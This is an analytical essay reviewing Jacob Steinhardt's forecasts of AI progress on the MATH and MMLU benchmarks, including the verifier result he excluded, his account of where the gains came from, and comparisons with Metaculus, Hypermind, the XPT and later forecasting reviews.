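In their main result, Lightman and colleagues solved 78.2% of the problems by using a verifier, compared with 69.6% by majority vote. They paid people to label the individual steps of GPT-4's solutions as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and collected about 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. They then trained the verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that each step was right. They multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution, so a solution with three steps at 90% each would score 73%. For each test problem, they picked the solution with the highest score.

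Lightman and colleagues worried that their verifier would fit too closely to the 7,500 training problems, so they also trained it on 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems and tested it on the other 500, chosen at random. This is a fair way to test a verifier, but it breaks the contest's rule against training on test problems. Steinhardt therefore excluded the 78.2% and counted the 69.6% from majority voting.

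Steinhardt was judging his own forecast, and the exclusion helped him slightly. A result of 78.2% would have been 5.2 points above his median instead of 3.4 below it. Linear interpolation between his median and his 80th percentile of 84% puts 78.2% at about the 64th percentile. Either result is well inside his range, so the ruling hardly affects how good the forecast looks, but it does change the direction of his error. He would have been too low on both benchmarks with 78.2%, as he had been in 2021, whereas with 69.6% he was a little high on MATH and a little low on MMLU. However, the rule was explicit, and he had published it before the result existed.

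The lower figure comes from 500 problems, so chance alone could move it by about 4 points either way. A score on the full test set could therefore have been anywhere from about the 32nd to the 52nd percentile of his forecast. GPT-4's original training data also probably included online copies of some of the problems. Lightman and colleagues found no clear signs of memorisation but could not rule out that it had raised the scores slightly.

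### Was he right for the right reasons?

In August 2023 Steinhardt also checked whether the gains had come from where he expected. He divided the gain on MATH as follows.

| Source of the gain | Steinhardt's estimate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's better balance of model size and training text | +4 points |
| GPT-4's larger size | +5 |
| More training text overall | +2 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 |
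| Less specialised mathematical training than Minerva | −1 |
| Total | +18 |

The actual gain was 19.3 points (69.6 − 50.3), slightly more than his total. The individual figures are a bigger problem, because OpenAI had not published enough about how it trained GPT-4 for outsiders to calculate them. In 2022 he had expected a larger model to add a couple of points, but in this breakdown he attributed 5 points to size. A breakdown made after the result is known, with entries that can be adjusted by a few points, will come close to the right total whatever the true causes were.

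The largest entry is also the most doubtful. Lightman and colleagues had GPT-4 write solutions to training problems, kept those with the right final answer, and trained it on them. They said this was only to teach it to write one step per line, not to give it new skills. Steinhardt thought it had probably improved accuracy anyway, because Huang and colleagues had raised a model's score on GSM8K from 74% to 82% with a similar technique in 2022. That result makes a gain plausible, but MATH is a different test, and nobody measured how much this training contributed to the 69.6%.

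With those reservations, Steinhardt's 2022 list was fairly accurate. He named better-trained models, larger models and better step-by-step reasoning as likely sources of progress, and OpenAI probably used all three in GPT-4. He was wrong about how step-by-step reasoning would improve, because he was thinking mostly of better prompts rather than further training.

Steinhardt's estimate of the gain from choosing among answers was better than the official result suggests. He could easily imagine a gain of 8 points over majority voting, and the verifier's gain was 8.6. He doubted that a good verifier for MATH would be easy to build, and it wasn't, but OpenAI built one within the year.

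He also admitted two oversights. He had estimated the effect of making a model larger while keeping its training text the same, but developers usually increase both. He had also forgotten that a new model can be worse than the old one in some respects. For example, OpenAI's specialised mathematical training used a collection of 1.5 billion tokens, which the model went through twice, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. OpenAI's collection was more carefully filtered, so Steinhardt guessed that its smaller size lowered the score by only about a point.

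Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed happened, although he had expected only some of them to. He concluded that he had underestimated how much innovation there would be only slightly, if at all. The record required OpenAI to release GPT-4 and someone to fine-tune it on mathematics within the year, and he thought neither had been obvious.

Steinhardt had expected the gains on MMLU to come mainly from general improvements in language models, and they did. He had also expected models to do better by writing out their reasoning, and had given a 20% chance that looking up text would matter. GPT-4 set the record without doing either. He probably underestimated how much scaling up would add. Better prompting methods already existed and would probably have raised GPT-4's score, but nobody had formally reported using them on MMLU.

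From this he drew four lessons for his next forecast:

- A new model can be better in one respect and worse in another.
- Training data can improve as well as model size.
- Companies may use training techniques that raise scores without reporting them.
- An obvious improvement may go unused because nobody has got around to it.

The first and last are reasons to expect less progress and the other two are reasons to expect more, so together they are a better reason to widen the range than to shift the median. Steinhardt took them as a reminder to allow for causes he had not thought of.

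### How he ranked the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked himself and Metaculus roughly equal at the top, followed by the AI experts and then the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), with Hypermind last. Three of these five had made forecasts for June 2023.

| | MATH median (result 69.6%) | MMLU median (result 86.4%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73%, 3.4 points too high | 82%, 4.4 points too low |
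| Metaculus | 74%, 4.4 points too high | Similar to Steinhardt's |
| Hypermind | 64.1%, 5.5 points too low | 72.5%, 13.9 points too low |

Steinhardt thought Metaculus had done slightly better than he had, because it had forecast a little more progress and his larger error was underestimating progress on MMLU. Two questions aren't really enough to tell which forecaster is better when the results are this close.

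Hypermind placed last because of its MMLU forecast, as the result was far outside its distribution. On MATH, its range was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result, which Steinhardt counted in Hypermind's favour. By October 2022, two months after the contest closed, Google's Flan-PaLM had passed Hypermind's MMLU median with a score of 75.2%. One commenter who had taken part asked whether Hypermind's figures still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. If so, some of the error came from out-of-date information rather than poor judgement.

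The XPT forecasts were harder to evaluate because they were for 2024 and 2030. Karger and colleagues had organised the XPT in 2022 to see whether superforecasters and domain experts could persuade each other about threats to humanity. Its participants forecast MATH and MMLU twice, around July and October. In August 2023 Steinhardt had no results to compare with those forecasts, so he used the latest Metaculus forecast for June 2024 as a stand-in for the actual results, reasoning that Metaculus had done well the year before and now had an extra year of information.

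The Metaculus medians for 2024 were 88.9% on MATH and 90.2% on MMLU, higher than those of both XPT groups. Steinhardt then looked at the probability Metaculus forecasters gave to each result exceeding a group's 95th percentile. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect this to happen 5% of the time.

| | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile on MATH | On MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
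| XPT AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | No forecast |

The experts' median on MATH for 2024 was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95%, lower than his 97.5%. He attributed this difference to practice at calibration, because novices tend to make their ranges too narrow.

He also looked at the superforecasters' first round, in which they put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the 50.3% that Minerva reached at about the time they were forecasting. He acknowledged that they may have run out of time, and that the experts may have looked better only because they had heard about Minerva sooner.

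The proxy was reasonable, but it favoured anyone who agreed with Metaculus, and Steinhardt had moved his forecast towards Metaculus only a year before. It showed that a better-informed crowd expected the XPT forecasters to be wrong, but it could not show that they were.

The ranking changed Steinhardt's view of experts. In 2022 he had thought they underestimated progress even more than the hired forecasters did, but a year later the experts who made formal forecasts had done better than the generalists. He thought this was partly due to selection, since experts who agree to register forecasts are more likely to be right, and partly to effort, since the XPT asked for numbers and offered a small reward for accuracy. He concluded that experts' formal forecasts deserved more trust than their casual remarks, and became somewhat more optimistic that experts could forecast well with some training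 and the right incentives.

### What happened in 2024

Steinhardt's MATH forecast for June 2024 is harder to grade than the one for 2023. The Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) resolved at 69.6% for June 2023, but its later dates were still unresolved after it closed in June 2025. The community's last median forecast for June 2024 seems to have been 91.1%, about 10 points above Steinhardt's.

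Barnett's question for January 2025 resolved at 94.8%, so the record in June 2024 was no higher than that if the two questions counted the same models. Linear interpolation between Steinhardt's median of 80.7% and his 95th percentile of 97.5% puts 94.8% at about the 88th percentile. His forecast may have been too low, but the result was not in the top 5% of his distribution.

The XPT's questions for 2024 have resolved. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in 2025 by the organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

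| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions, which supports Steinhardt's ranking of the two groups. However, his proxy may have made the superforecasters look worse than they were. If these figures are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, neither the MATH nor the MMLU result exceeded the superforecasters' 95th percentile, although Metaculus had put the chances of exceeding it at 25% and 50%, respectively.

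Although experts did better on the AI questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that across the 38 questions that had resolved, there was almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields. The experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster progress in both fields, which helped them on AI, where progress was fast, and hurt them on carbon capture, where it was slow. Their advantage on the AI questions may therefore be due as much to optimism as to knowledge.

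Individual forecasters in the XPT also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which suits such a formula, so the finding may not apply to AI benchmarks. Still, it somewhat supports starting from the trend, as Steinhardt did in 2022.

### Did forecasters keep underestimating progress?

Two later reviews seem to disagree. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. It judged that their median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly close to the actual scores.

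| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

That judgement is a little generous. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%, but later revised the result to 72.6%, which is 12.6 points above the forecast. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. The errors are still much smaller than the crowd's on MATH in 2022, even though several of the scores rose by 30 points or more in a year.

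Many of the Cybench forecasters who explained their answers mistakenly relied on how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend. In 2021, Steinhardt had also expected slow progress on MATH because the problems were hard. Outside benchmarks, the survey's largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

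Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that his own forecasts were also too low.

The two reviews covered different people. Epoch AI analysed a survey by AI Digest, which recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd compared several groups, including generalists and members of the public who had no particular reason to expect rapid progress. The AI Digest respondents may well have been roughly right about benchmarks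 while most other people's forecasts were too low.

Their outlook may not be the whole explanation. Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. The survey also ended in 2025, while Todd's review ran well into 2026, and this made a large difference on FrontierMath. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. Todd forecast in March 2025 that the score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but it passed that level in 2025 and had reached 94% by September 2026.
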